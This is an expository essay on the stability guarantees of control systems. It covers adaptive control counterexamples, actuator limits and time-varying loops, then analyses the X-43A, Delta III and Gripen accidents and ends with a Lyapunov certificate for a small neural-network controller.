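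An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, which is attractive when the designer knows little about the plant. In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model that responds as the plant should, and the controller adjusts its gains to make the plant's output match the model's. By about 1980, theorists had proved that several such controllers were globally stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many more poles (roots of the transfer function's denominator) than zeros (roots of its numerator) the plant has, and had an upper limit on the number of poles. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that real plants have no such upper limit, because they always contain fast dynamics and small delays that the model leaves out.

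In their example the designer believes that the plant is $2/(s+1)$, but it is really

$$P(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The extra pair of poles is about fifteen times faster than the modelled pole and so well damped that it hardly rings. The reference model is $3/(s+3)$, and the controller computes $u = k_r r - K y$ from the target $r$ and the measured output $y$. If the designer's model were right, $k_r = 1.5$ and $K = 1$ would reproduce the reference model exactly.

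With fixed gains, the closed loop around the real plant has the characteristic equation $s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0$. The loop is stable for positive $K$ up to about 17, so the ideal controller has a gain margin of about 17, or nearly 25 dB.

The adaptive controller changes both gains according to the error $e = y - y_m$, where $y_m$ is the reference model's output:

$$\dot k_r = -r\,e, \qquad \dot K = y\,e.$$

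Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, started it from $k_r = 1.14$ and $K = 0.65$, and simulated these cases among others:

| Target $r$ | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
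| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Slow drift, then unstable |

The adaptation law multiplies the error by a signal and integrates the product, and the control law multiplies the result by the same signal. If the signal is $c\sin\omega t$ and the error is $a\sin(\omega t + \varphi)$, their product has an average of $\tfrac12 ac\cos\varphi$, so its integral grows in proportion to time. The path from error to command therefore has no finite gain, and the small-gain test does not apply to it. At 16.1 rad/s the real loop lags by 180°, so the growing correction reinforces the error. At 8 rad/s the lag is only 133°, and the loop in the second row settled despite the unbounded gain.

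Persistent disturbances do their damage by a different route, which is easiest to follow in the last row of the table. With a target of zero, the error is simply the measured output $z$, which includes the disturbance, so $\dot K = z^2$. A square is never negative, so $K$ can only rise. For a constant disturbance $d$, feedback leaves $z = d/(1+2K)$, and

$$(1+2K)^2\,\dot K = d^2.$$

With $d = 3$, the controller raises $K$ from 0.65 to the stability limit of 17 in about 800 seconds, using up its own gain margin. For most of that time the output stays close to constant and even improves a little as the gain rises, so an observer would see nothing wrong. A disturbance half as large takes four times as long, but any constant disturbance, however small, is unsafe if it lasts.

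In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) corrected errors in the first simulations and concluded that the existing algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. In the milder 1985 version, they accepted the algorithms where something else guarantees stability, such as a switch to a known stable backup controller.

### Åström's explanation and the repairs

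The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström of Lund, who thought that the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but this controller adjusts two. In the example, every pair of gains with $k_r = K + 0.5$ gives the right steady output. The ideal gains, $k_r = 1.5$ and $K = 1$, are on that line, and so are $k_r = 17.5$ and $K = 17$, where the loop is about to go unstable. The starting gains are almost on it. The data give no basis for choosing between these pairs, so a disturbance can push the gains along the line.

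A sinusoidal target lets the controller determine both parameters. Åström argued that the unmodelled poles then do no harm if the sinusoid is slow enough, and large enough to outweigh any fast inputs or noise. He summed up his advice as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". If the designer can't choose the target, the controller can monitor how informative its signals are, and add a probing signal or stop adapting when they aren't informative enough.

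Rohrs and colleagues granted that enough excitation gives the loop some tolerance of model error, but warned that the tolerance may be extremely small. They also noted that the sinusoids that destabilised their example count as sufficient excitation by the usual measure. The excitation has to be at frequencies where the model is good, so the designer still has to know roughly where it stops being good. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the Rohrs counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and argues that engineers need explanations and remedies for such failures before they can trust the technology. One of the failures he lists is bursting, in which a loop that has been working well suddenly performs badly. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, derives a lower bound on how bad bursting can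 get for a wide class of algorithms when excitation is insufficient.

Other repairs change the adaptation law. Projection stops each gain at a preset limit. The σ-modification adds a leak that pulls the gains back towards zero, which changes the drift equation above to

$$\dot K = z^2 - \sigma K.$$

With $\sigma = 0.075$ and the same disturbance of 3, $K$ now settles at about 2.8. By the same calculation, a constant disturbance would have to reach about 40 to push $K$ to 17, so this fix replaces an assumption about the plant's order with a bound on the disturbance. It also reduces accuracy, because the leak keeps pulling the gains away from their correct values even when there is no disturbance. The e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error.

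*Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010) reports flight tests of the counterexample on a small drone with a commercial autopilot and an adaptive controller that corrected the turn-rate commands. Software added a second-order lag with a natural frequency of 1.5 rad/s and a damping ratio of 0.45, and the target oscillated at 1.6 rad/s, where the total phase lag was 180°. With the standard adaptive controller, the gains drifted and the controller's commands exceeded 100 degrees per second. With adaptation 1.5 times as fast, the gains diverged after 110 seconds. Even without the added lag, the gains drifted slowly. Xargay and colleagues thought that only the autopilot's own limits on its commands had saved the simulated aircraft in ground simulations before the flights.

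The e-modification kept the drone stable, but the drone no longer followed even the constant part of the target. The L1 controller, which some of the team had developed, estimates the combined effect of all model errors very quickly and sends the correction through a low-pass filter, so that only slow corrections reach the aircraft. It kept the drone stable and following the constant part of the target, but not the oscillation, which was too fast for the filter. When the team switched it on after the standard controller had gone unstable, the drone recovered in about 1.5 seconds.

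Before adding the lag, the team had tuned the standard controller and the L1 controller to the same simulated delay margin of about 0.15 seconds. The lag was equivalent to a delay of about a second at the test frequency, far outside that margin, so the margin gave no basis for predicting that only one controller would survive.

L1 control comes with a theorem, which has conditions of its own. If $G$ is the plant, $M$ the reference model and $C$ the filter, then

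$$H = \frac{GM}{CG + (1-C)M} \;\text{ must be stable, and }\; \|H(1-C)\|_{L_1}\, L < 1.$$

The norm is the largest factor by which the peak of a signal can grow, and $L$ limits how steeply the disturbance can vary with the output. The second condition is another small-gain test. Both conditions contain $G$, which is unknown in this theory, so the designer can check them only for a set of plants that she believes includes the real one.

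Researchers also disagree about whether the filter helps. *L1-Adaptive Control* analysed a simple plant with all its states measured and found that adding the filter makes performance and robustness worse than in the standard scheme. *Comments on L1-adaptive control* also examines the claimed performance gains, using very simple examples. L1's developers reject these criticisms. The drone flights are evidence that one tuned controller coped with one kind of added lag, so they can't settle a dispute about the method in general.

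Gain and phase margins are not defined while a controller is adapting, because the loop is then nonlinear. Hussain (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control*, addresses this by using projection to keep the gains within known limits and treating them as unknown and free to vary in any way inside those limits. The circle criterion, a classical test for such loops, can then guarantee stability. A simplified version for the Rohrs plant requires the real part of $P(j\omega)$ to stay above $-1/K_{\max}$ at every frequency. The lowest value of the real part is $-0.158$, so the loop is stable for any $K$ between zero and about 6.3, however quickly $K$ changes. The limit for a constant $K$ was 17.

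That restores a guarantee, but the calculation used all three poles. For the designer's first-order model, the real part is always positive, so the same test would permit any positive $K$. Hussain's thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), also requires measurements of every state of the modelled plant, as the linear-quadratic regulator did for its margins.

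### Actuator limits

Every actuator has a maximum output. As an example, an unstable machine's deviation $x$ from its resting point obeys $\dot x = x + u$, and its controller is $u = -3x$. The loop transfer function, $3/(s-1)$, has a phase margin of 70.5°, and the loop is stable at any gain above one third of its nominal value.

If the actuator can push no harder than 1, then at $x = 1$ the controller commands 3 but gets only 1. The effective gain has fallen to a third of its design value, which is the lower limit of the gain margin. Beyond $x = 1$, the instability pushes outwards harder than the actuator can push back, so $x$ grows whatever the controller does. The margins are therefore correct for small deviations but do not apply to deviations above 1.

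Actuators also have a maximum rate of change, $R$. A command $A\sin\omega t$ changes at up to $A\omega$. When that is well above $R$, the actuator moves at full speed all the time and its output becomes a triangle wave that trails behind the command. Compared with the command, the main sine wave in that output has

$$\text{gain } \frac{4R}{\pi A\omega}, \qquad \text{lag } \arccos\frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}.$$

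These formulas hold once $A\omega$ exceeds about $1.86R$. If the command's peak rate is twice the maximum rate, the gain drops to 0.64 and the lag is 38°. Larger commands reduce the gain and increase the lag further.

For the unstable machine, the critical case is $A\omega = \sqrt6\,R$, at a frequency of 1.2 rad/s. The effective gain there is 0.52 of the design value and the extra lag is 50°. Each change is within its own margin, but together they bring the loop to the edge of instability. The corresponding swing in $x$ has an amplitude of about $0.68R$, and smaller swings die out while larger ones grow.

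This calculation is approximate because it ignores everything in the triangle wave except its main sine wave. An exact one gives a similar picture. If the actuator starts at zero, the most it can do is push back with a force that grows as $Rt$, which gives

$$x(t) = (x_0 - R)\,e^t + R(1+t).$$

If the starting deviation $x_0$ is larger than $R$, no controller can recover the machine. With $R = 0.5$, it cannot recover from a deviation of 0.6, even though the actuator's maximum push of 1 would have been enough if applied in time. Such rate limits contributed to the loss of Gripen fighters.

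Engineers can extend the proof to cover a limited actuator, for example by using the integral quadratic constraints described earlier or by finding a region of starting states from which the machine always recovers. For the unstable machine with the force limit alone, that region is $|x| < 1$. If a disturbance of up to 0.4 also pushes on the machine, the region shrinks to $|x| < 0.6$. The new guarantee therefore depends on bounds on the disturbance and on how far the machine has strayed when the controller takes over, neither of which is part of the gain and phase margins. No certificate can cover every state of an unstable plant with a limited actuator, because the plant cannot recover from some of them.

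### Margins at frozen operating points

An aircraft's response changes with speed, altitude and fuel load. Engineers usually choose many flight conditions (Grauer used 203 for the X-59), treat the aircraft as constant at each one, and compute the margins there. This frozen-time analysis assumes that the aircraft changes slowly compared with the motions the controller has to damp.

A loop can be stable at every frozen point and still be unstable when it moves between them. Take

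$$L(s) = \frac{k}{s(s+1)}, \qquad \ddot x + \dot x + kx = 0,$$

where $k$ includes the strength of an actuator that varies between 1 and 8. For any constant $k$ in that range, the gain can rise without limit, and the phase margin is between 52° at $k=1$ and 20° at $k=8$. That just meets NASA's dispersed guideline for a launch vehicle's rigid body.

Now let $k$ alternate, with 0.63 seconds at 8 followed by 1.21 seconds at 1. If $x$ starts at rest at a distance $X$ from its target, the strong setting pulls it to the target, where it arrives at speed. The weak setting then lets it coast out on the other side. It stops at a distance of

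$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{1}}\; e^{-(0.63+1.21)/2}\, X \approx 1.13\,X,$$

where the exponential is the effect of damping. Every 1.84 seconds the swing grows by 13%, so it doubles in about ten seconds. The mechanism resembles a child pumping a swing, and no margin at a constant $k$ can detect it because the energy comes from the changes in $k$.

One way to handle a varying $k$ is the small-gain test, which remains valid when the unknown error changes with time. Writing $k = 2.5 + \delta$ treats the variation as an error $\delta$ around the fixed loop $1/(s^2+s+2.5)$, whose largest gain is $1/1.5$. The loop is therefore stable as long as $|\delta|$ stays below 1.5, so $k$ can vary between 1 and 4 at any speed. To allow a wider range, the designer has to limit how fast $k$ can change. If the frozen loops are all stable by a uniform amount, the varying loop is also stable when $k$ changes slowly enough,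 and a Lyapunov function that depends on $k$ can give a numerical limit on the rate. The designer then needs evidence that $k$ stays within both the range and the rate limit, including after a sudden event such as the failure of a control surface.

In the Rohrs simulation with the 16.1 rad/s target, the loop diverged while its gains were still well inside the region where the linearised loop was stable. Checking the current gains against a chart of stable values would have given no warning.

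### Exact implementation

A proof about a controller $C$ applies to a machine only if the machine's computer runs $C$. In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997), Keel and Bhattacharyya claimed that optimal and robust design methods can produce controllers that fail if their coefficients are off by a tiny amount. This was awkward for robust control, because a controller designed to tolerate large errors in the plant might not tolerate a rounding error in its own coefficients. The claim drew published replies, and how serious the problem is depends on the source of the fragility.

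One source of controller fragility is a loop with poor margins. Multiplying every coefficient in the controller's numerator by 1.0001 has the same effect on the loop as an actuator that is 0.01% too strong. With $q = \sigma = 9600$, Doyle's optimal controller could tolerate no more than that, so it is as fragile to errors in its own coefficients as to errors in the plant. An ordinary gain margin would reveal this, and the remedy is a different design.

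A controller can also be fragile because of how the engineer programs it. Suppose it contains a digital low-pass filter with the denominator $(z-0.99)^4$, which is stable because all four roots are inside the unit circle. Multiplied out, the last coefficient is $0.99^4 = 0.96059601$. If that coefficient is too small by $10^{-8}$, the roots satisfy $(z-0.99)^4 = 10^{-8}$, and one of them is $z = 1$, on the edge of instability. Storing the coefficient in single precision can introduce a larger error. If the engineer instead programs the same filter as four first-order stages in series, each stage can tolerate an error of about 1% in its own coefficient, so the design doesn't need to change.

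The small-gain test can check for both kinds of fragility because it treats plant and controller errors the same way. The trolley's loop tolerates a relative error of 74% at its most sensitive frequency. If the controller's response is off by 10% there, the plant's may be off by at most 58%, since $1.1 \times 1.58 \approx 1.74$. An engineer can therefore include coefficient errors in the uncertainty set and prove stability for all of them, though this leaves a smaller allowance for the plant. She must then assume a limit on rounding errors, but she can calculate it from the number format, so it is much easier to justify than a limit on a plant's unmodelled dynamics.

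A computer that updates its command every $h$ seconds, and needs one full period to calculate it, adds a delay of about $1.5h$, which counts against the delay margin. The trolley's delay margin is 1.8 seconds, so the update period can be as long as about 1.2 seconds if nothing else in the loop adds delay. A loop a hundred times faster needs an update at least every 12 milliseconds, and the proof then depends on the software never missing that deadline.

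## Flight failures caused by wrong or incomplete models

After an accident, investigators sometimes recompute a stability margin from better models, and the result can be compared with the preflight figure. The loss of NASA's first X-43A in June 2001 is an unusually clear case because the investigators published both figures. The Delta III rocket in 1998 and the Gripen fighter in 1989 and 1993 failed for partly different reasons. The rocket's designers had disregarded a vibration that later made it unstable, and the fighter's control surfaces could not move as fast as the pilot and the computer together commanded.

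### The loss of the X-43A

The X-43A was a 12-foot uncrewed aircraft for testing a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. A B-52 bomber carried it up, attached to the nose of a rocket adapted from the first stage of Pegasus, an air-launched satellite launcher. The rocket was meant to accelerate the X-43A to seven times the speed of sound (Mach 7) and release it.

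Pegasus normally starts at 40,000 feet and Mach 0.8, and its first stage reaches more than Mach 7. According to Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill's *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*, this was faster than the project wanted, so it launched the rocket at 24,000 feet and Mach 0.5 to use up the excess energy. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) instead attributes the low trajectory to a limit on the weight that the B-52 could carry.

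The rocket had to pass the speed of sound in much denser air than usual. The force on a fin at a given angle is proportional to the dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the speed. At Mach 1 the dynamic pressure was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. Each degree of fin movement therefore had roughly twice the usual effect, and an unchanged autopilot would have had a loop gain nearly 7 dB higher. The engineers had chosen this trajectory and expected the higher pressure, but they had much less experience of how the rocket behaved under it.

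The motor ignited about five seconds after the drop, and the rocket began to pitch up at eight seconds. At about 11.5 seconds it started to roll from side to side 2.5 times a second, further each time. The rudder also swung further each time, against air loads larger than the engineers had predicted. At 13 seconds, fewer than four cycles after the rolling began, the rudder's electric actuator reached its current limit and stalled. The rocket then slewed more than 8° sideways. At 13.5 seconds the right-hand fin broke off, and the left fin, the rudder and the wing soon followed. Range controllers ended the flight at 48.6 seconds.

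The wreckage sank in about 1,200 feet of water and nobody tried to recover it, so the investigators worked from radioed flight data, ground tests and models. They examined 613 possible faults and found that 11 had contributed directly to the loss and another three might have. The board judged the root cause to be a control system that was deficient for this trajectory because inaccurate models had "overestimated the system margins".

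### What was wrong with the models

The fin actuator models misrepresented some electronic and mechanical parts and understated the compliance, which is how far the mechanism flexes under load. In the aerodynamic model, the engineers made an error when they incorporated wind-tunnel data, and they misinterpreted other results because they had too few of them. They also left out the changes that heat protection made to the vehicle's outer shape. The board found smaller errors in the mass properties. Some of the faulty models came from Pegasus, and others were specific to the X-43A's rocket.

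An actuator error can reduce the gain margin even if the actuator is no stronger than the model predicts, so checking only its strength can miss the error. Suppose the motor of the trolley from the earlier sections has the predicted strength but also a further lag of half a second that the model omits, which multiplies the loop by $1/(0.5s+1)$. The phase then reaches $-180^\circ$ at 0.71 rad/s instead of 1 rad/s. The loop gain is higher at this lower frequency, so the gain margin falls from 4 to 2.25, or from 12 dB to 7 dB.

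Before the flight, the predicted gain margin in roll was 8 dB, so the fins could be 2.5 times as effective as in the model before the loop became unstable. The requirement was 6 dB, NASA's customary figure. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board recomputed the margin from corrected nominal models and got less than 2 dB. The corrections removed more than 6 dB, or more than a factor of two in gain. If the design had only just met the requirement, the same corrections would have made it unstable.

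Yet the corrected nominal loop was still stable, so it did not explain the accident. The investigators could reproduce the loss only when they also varied the parameters within their uncertainties. Only 2 dB of margin remained, and three further gain errors of 8% in the same direction would use it up, since $1.08^3 \approx 1.26$, which is 2 dB. In the engineers' preflight dispersed analysis, the uncertainty set was too small for the aerodynamics, the actuators and the control system, and it was centred on the wrong model.

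The board concluded that no single factor caused the loss, because both its linear analysis and its nonlinear simulation reproduced the loss only when they included all the modelling errors and the uncertainty variations. Outsiders can't check how much each error contributed, because NASA (2003) withheld the two chapters of detailed findings, citing export controls, proprietary information and material that preceded official decisions. It is therefore also unclear how far the investigators had to vary the uncertain parameters, and a loop with less than 2 dB of margin is easy to destabilise in a model. The fall in margin from 8 dB to under 2 dB is firmer evidence, because the investigators supported their analysis with new mechanical tests of the fin actuators and wind-tunnel tests of a 6% scale model.

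An earlier Pegasus had similar trouble in March 1999 while carrying a satellite called WIRE. It rolled and slewed far off its intended attitude between Mach 0.9 and Mach 1.2, then recovered and put the satellite into the right orbit. Engineers changed the autopilot and improved the aerodynamic and actuator models, and later Pegasus flights with these changes succeeded. But those flights all launched much higher than the X-43A and met much lower dynamic pressure, so their success was weak evidence that the models would be good enough for the X-43A's trajectory.

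The failure came during the boost, which relied on a modified version of an existing rocket. According to Marshall and colleagues, the project team had considered two other parts of the mission high-risk, the separation of the X-43A from its rocket and the engine test. The team prepared for the separation with wind-tunnel tests, a test of the pistons that push the two vehicles apart and a full-scale rehearsal on the ground.

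### The next two flights

The project spent two years preparing to fly again and changed the rocket and its trajectory as well as the models. The team removed about 3,400 pounds of propellant so the rocket could start at the usual 40,000 feet and Mach 0.8 and still release the X-43A near Mach 7. This change lowered the dynamic pressure near the speed of sound. Adding a second motor to each fin actuator doubled the torque the actuator could withstand. Engineers revised the aerodynamic model using results from 11 new wind-tunnel test series, updated the actuator model extensively, and developed independent simulations of boost and separation.

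The revised models described the rocket more accurately, and the higher launch kept it closer to conditions in which Pegasus had already flown. Because the team made all these changes at once, we can't tell from the later successes how much of the improvement came from the models. A team that distrusts its uncertainty set can widen the set or operate the machine in conditions where it has better data, and this team did some of both.

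The second flight, on 27 March 2004, went well. The rocket released the X-43A at Mach 6.95, compared with a target of 7.08, and within 140 feet of the intended altitude. The scramjet ran for about 11 seconds and accelerated the vehicle. The third and last flight was on 16 November 2004. *X-43A Final Flight Observations* (Grindle, 2011) gives a top speed under power of Mach 9.68 and reports that all systems on both the rocket and the aircraft performed well.

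One prediction was still wrong. After separating on the second flight, the X-43A took longer than expected to reach the angle to the airflow that the engine test required. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to a probable miscalculation of the trim pitching moment, the turning effect that the control surfaces must balance to hold the nose at a steady angle. The uncertainty model for the separation did not include this error, so no number of simulations with it could have predicted the delay. The aircraft reached the right angle just as the 2.5 seconds allowed for separation ran out, and the engine test went ahead on schedule.

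For the third flight, the team used data from the second to choose modifications and severe test cases, but decided not to update the models. The aircraft was again slower than predicted, although Grindle notes that a change to the controller's gains helped it recover faster. The real vehicle therefore lay outside one of its uncertainty sets even after a nine-month investigation and two years of work on the models, though the mismatch did no harm this time.

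### The vibration left out of the Delta III design

The Delta III was Boeing's successor to the Delta II rocket. Its computer steered it by controlling the main engine, two small vernier engines and the swivelling nozzles of three of its strap-on solid-fuel motors. A rocket like this twists and rocks in many patterns, called modes, each with its own frequency. Engineers identified 56 roll modes when they designed the roll control. On 26 August 1998, a 4 Hz mode made the rocket unstable.

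Boeing (1998) explained that the designers had left this mode out because they based the control system on experience with Delta II, where the roll mode that mattered most at liftoff had remained dominant throughout the first phase of flight. The 4 Hz mode, in which the three solid motors that ignite in the air rocked back and forth in unison, was not significant at liftoff. As the motors that ignite on the ground burned and became lighter, this rocking affected the whole rocket more, and the mode became significant 40 to 50 seconds into the flight.

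The controller's corrections then made the roll worse. It swivelled the nozzles of the solid motors back and forth until their hydraulic fluid ran out and the nozzles stopped moving. About 72 seconds after liftoff, the rocket flew through a wind shear, turned 25 to 35° sideways and began to break up, and its automatic destruct system fired.

Boeing had said in an earlier statement that the oscillation smoothed out once the nozzles stopped, so the rocket's structure was not producing the growing oscillation by itself. The mode grew only with feedback, like the swing of the trolley's hanging load when the camera was late. The rocket was still lost, because the nozzles were stuck in position and eventually turned it over.

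Known physical effects were enough to explain the accident. Afterwards, the investigation team predicted the same failure in the control system's stability analysis, and Boeing asked an independent party to check the findings. The remedy was a change to the control software. Boeing gave no stability margins in either statement, so this loss has no before-and-after figure like the one for the X-43A. The statements do show that the design relied on a judgement about which modes mattered, and that this judgement was carried over from another rocket.

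The plant also changed as the propellant burned, and the 4 Hz mode, harmless at liftoff, became dangerous. Computing margins at many frozen points along the flight would have revealed this only if the model at each point had included that mode.

### The Gripen crashes

The Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, is aerodynamically unstable, so its computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it flying. The pilot steers with the same surfaces. The first prototype, whose crash Stein used in his lecture, crashed while landing in gusty wind in February 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project* reported that the chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error and that much of the attention was on the computerised steering. FV-nytt (1994), the Swedish air force's magazine, later reported that a parliamentary commission thought the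 government should have told parliament more clearly about problems with the control system in the years before the 1989 crash.

On 8 August 1993 the same pilot was displaying the first production Gripen over central Stockholm. According to Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish accident report, an automatic trim function switched itself off during a slow left turn, as designed, and he held the stick 2° to the right to compensate. He then moved the stick further right to end the turn. The movement was about as large as the one he had practised, but because the stick was already to the right, it reached its stop. The aircraft rolled unexpectedly fast and went past level.

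When the pilot corrected, the control surfaces began moving at their maximum rate and lagged behind the commands. His corrections therefore took effect late and the aircraft swung further, which is known as a pilot-induced oscillation. The computer's stabilising commands then added to the pilot's, and the nose pitched up beyond recovery about 2.5 seconds after he had started to leave the turn. He ejected unhurt. The aircraft fell on an island beside a bridge, and about 15 people reported injuries, mostly fairly slight.

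The investigators blamed an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot command more than the surfaces could deliver. They did not name an error in the model of the airframe or the actuators as the cause. While developing this version of the software, engineers had already found that the aircraft could pitch up out of control. They assumed that a pilot would not steer in a way that used up the margin, so they judged it sufficient and left the behaviour out of the pilots' manual.

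Statens haverikommission considered the engineers' judgement reasonable, but thought that what they knew about pilot-induced oscillations at the rate limit should have led them to analyse the problem more deeply. They had studied rate limits thoroughly for landing. In simulations, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control once the surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time at their maximum rate. Nobody had studied the limits as closely over the rest of the permitted range of flight.

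The pilots also moved the stick less actively in the simulator than in real flight. For three test pilots, a measure of stick activity during landing averaged 14, 24 and 11 in flight but 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator, with similar turbulence. The simulator did not move, its outside view was simple, and the pilots were under a different kind of stress. An engineer who took typical stick movements from the simulator would underestimate how often a pilot might drive the control surfaces to their limit.

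The aircraft had a rate-limit warning, intended for test pilots. To avoid false alarms from certain sensors, engineers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second without analysing the effect on each one. On the day of the crash, the rate-limit warning appeared when the pilot no longer had enough control to recover. Earlier that year, evaluation pilots had found it distracting. They noticed no deterioration in handling when it came on, and recommended changing its level or removing it.

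A conventional stability margin would have been of limited use here. Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, give 45° as the typical phase margin for the control system of an unstable modern fighter, and warn that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces it. The aircraft that crashed may have had a different margin. By the formula in the previous section, a surface lags by 45° when the command's peak rate is about 2.2 times the surface's maximum rate. The exact point of instability also depends on the loss of gain, but a pilot who moves the stick hard enough can use up a 45° margin even if that figure is accurate.

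Some model error was involved, because the engineers' assumption about how pilots steer was an informal model, and it was wrong for a low-level display. The production aircraft was also lighter than the test aircraft on which they had validated the software, and its stick needed less force and could travel further in roll. The investigators could not say how much each difference mattered, but considered that together they had contributed.

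The pilot broke two display limits by flying below the minimum height and by averaging an angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the air) of 21.7° during the turn, above the permitted 20°. But simulations after the crash showed that the aircraft could pitch up out of control at angles well below 20°, so obeying that limit would not have removed the danger.

The investigators nevertheless concluded that the aircraft was airworthy and found no technical fault that had contributed to the crash. Every Gripen had the same weakness. This illustrates the difference between certification and assurance. The aircraft had passed its type review and delivery inspection, but confidence in it still depended on an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested hard enough.

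Saab responded by changing the controller. FlightGlobal reported that a later version of the software contained 11 filters, which limit stick movements as the control surfaces approach their maximum rates and eliminate the delay when the pilot reverses the stick quickly.

### Four kinds of cause

Each of these losses had several causes, which fall into four groups:

| Kind of cause | X-43A, 2001 | Delta III, 1998 | Gripen, 1993 |
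|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | Actuator flexibility, aerodynamic data, mass | None reported | None named as a cause |
| Omitted dynamics | Possibly structural flexing and unsteady airflow | The 4 Hz roll mode | The pilot's reactions under stress |
| New conditions | Twice the usual dynamic pressure | Delta II experience applied to a new rocket | Display flying in a lighter aircraft with a different stick |
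| Limits reached | Rudder actuator stalled | Hydraulic fluid ran out | Control surfaces at maximum rate |

A wrong value is the easiest of these to allow for, because the engineer has the right equation and can vary the number in it. For the X-43A, this would have meant using wider ranges for quantities such as actuator flexibility. Varying parameters does not help with an omitted mode, such as the Delta III's at 4 Hz, because the model has no term for it. An engineer can cover an omitted mode with a general frequency-dependent error, as in the small-gain test, but only if the bound on that error is large enough at the mode's frequency. Few designers would make it that large at 4 Hz for a mode they had dismissed.

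The row for new conditions has an entry in every column. In all three cases, engineers relied on experience with an earlier or slightly different vehicle. Pegasus had flown successfully, Delta II flight data showed one dominant roll mode, and test pilots had flown the Gripen prototypes many times. The data supported claims about those vehicles in those conditions, but could not establish whether the same claims held for the new vehicle or conditions. This suggests rechecking an uncertainty set when the vehicle, trajectory or use changes, even if the margins still look comfortable.

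Actuator limits triggered only one of the three accidents. The X-43A was already rolling out of control when its rudder stalled, and the Delta III's hydraulic fluid ran out because the loop was already unstable. Better models of the small oscillations could have revealed both problems before any limit mattered. With the Gripen, reaching the limit set off the oscillation. A larger phase margin gives some protection against this, but to find out how much, an engineer has to analyse the aircraft with the limit included and make assumptions about what the pilot might do.

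### How much weight the cases can bear

These accidents are in the literature because something went wrong, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a certificate misleads. Three losses would be a loss rate of 3% if engineers had relied on comparable analyses for 100 vehicles, but 0.03% if they had done so for 10,000. None of the investigations gives the number of such vehicles, which would be hard to count because someone would have to decide which rockets, fighters and experimental aircraft had comparable analyses.

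Counting accidents would also miss wrong margins that did no harm. The X-43A's rocket was stable in the corrected nominal models, so a rocket with the same modelling errors and slightly more favourable parameters could have flown normally. Its engineers would still have believed the margin was 8 dB when it was below 2 dB, and no accident investigation would have revealed the error. There may be many such vehicles or hardly any.

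One good counterexample is still enough to show that a computed margin can be badly wrong. The X-43A's roll margin exceeded its requirement by 2 dB before the flight but fell more than 4 dB short after the corrections. The Delta III is weaker evidence because Boeing gave no margins. The Gripen is weaker still because its investigators did not dispute any computed margin. It better supports the point that an accurate margin can leave out something important.

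For both rockets, the same kind of stability analysis accounted for the loss once it used better models. The error was therefore in the premise that the plant belonged to the uncertainty set, not in the theorems. This counts in favour of the method, but less than it seems to, because the investigators already knew about which axis and at what frequency each rocket had become unstable, and could keep looking for model errors until the analysis agreed. Predicting the next flight is a harder test. The X-43A's revised models correctly predicted the boost, though on an easier trajectory, but the separation models failed to predict the pitching moment.

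The analysis still helped engineers fix the rockets, because it connected a growing roll to particular errors in the model. Boeing could correct the Delta III's instability in software. A more accurate linear model would not have helped the Gripen in the same way, because every margin computed from it would have been valid only if the control surfaces could always keep up with their commands.

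## Certificates for neural network controllers

The X-43A's computed margin was wrong because the rocket lay outside the uncertainty set. A certificate for a neural controller can fail in the same way, because it too proves only that the controller stabilises every plant in a stated set. This is harder to prove for a neural controller because the network is nonlinear and a Nyquist plot needs a linear loop, so researchers usually look for a Lyapunov function instead.

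### A Lyapunov function for a two-neuron network

The unstable machine used earlier to illustrate actuator limits has a deviation $x$ that obeys $\dot x = x + u$. Its controller commands $-3x$, limited to 1 in either direction. That limited controller is already a small neural network. It has two neurons with a common activation function, $\text{ReLU}(z)$, which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise:

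$$u(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(3x+1) + \text{ReLU}(3x-1).$$

Suppose the motor delivers $g$ times the commanded force, where $g$ is unknown and can vary between 0.75 and 1.25. The machine's dynamics are then $\dot x = x + g\,u(x)$.

A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every possible motion. Here $V = x^2$ works. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = 2x\,\big(x + g\,u(x)\big).$$

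The weakest permitted motor has $g = 0.75$. For $x$ between 0 and 1/3 the command is $-3x$, so $\dot V = 2x^2(1-3g)$, which is at most $-2.5x^2$. For $x$ above 1/3 the command is $-1$, so $\dot V = 2x(x-g)$, which is negative when $x < g$. The same argument applies to negative $x$ by symmetry. So if the machine starts with $|x| < 0.75$, it returns to its target for every permitted motor, even one whose strength keeps changing.

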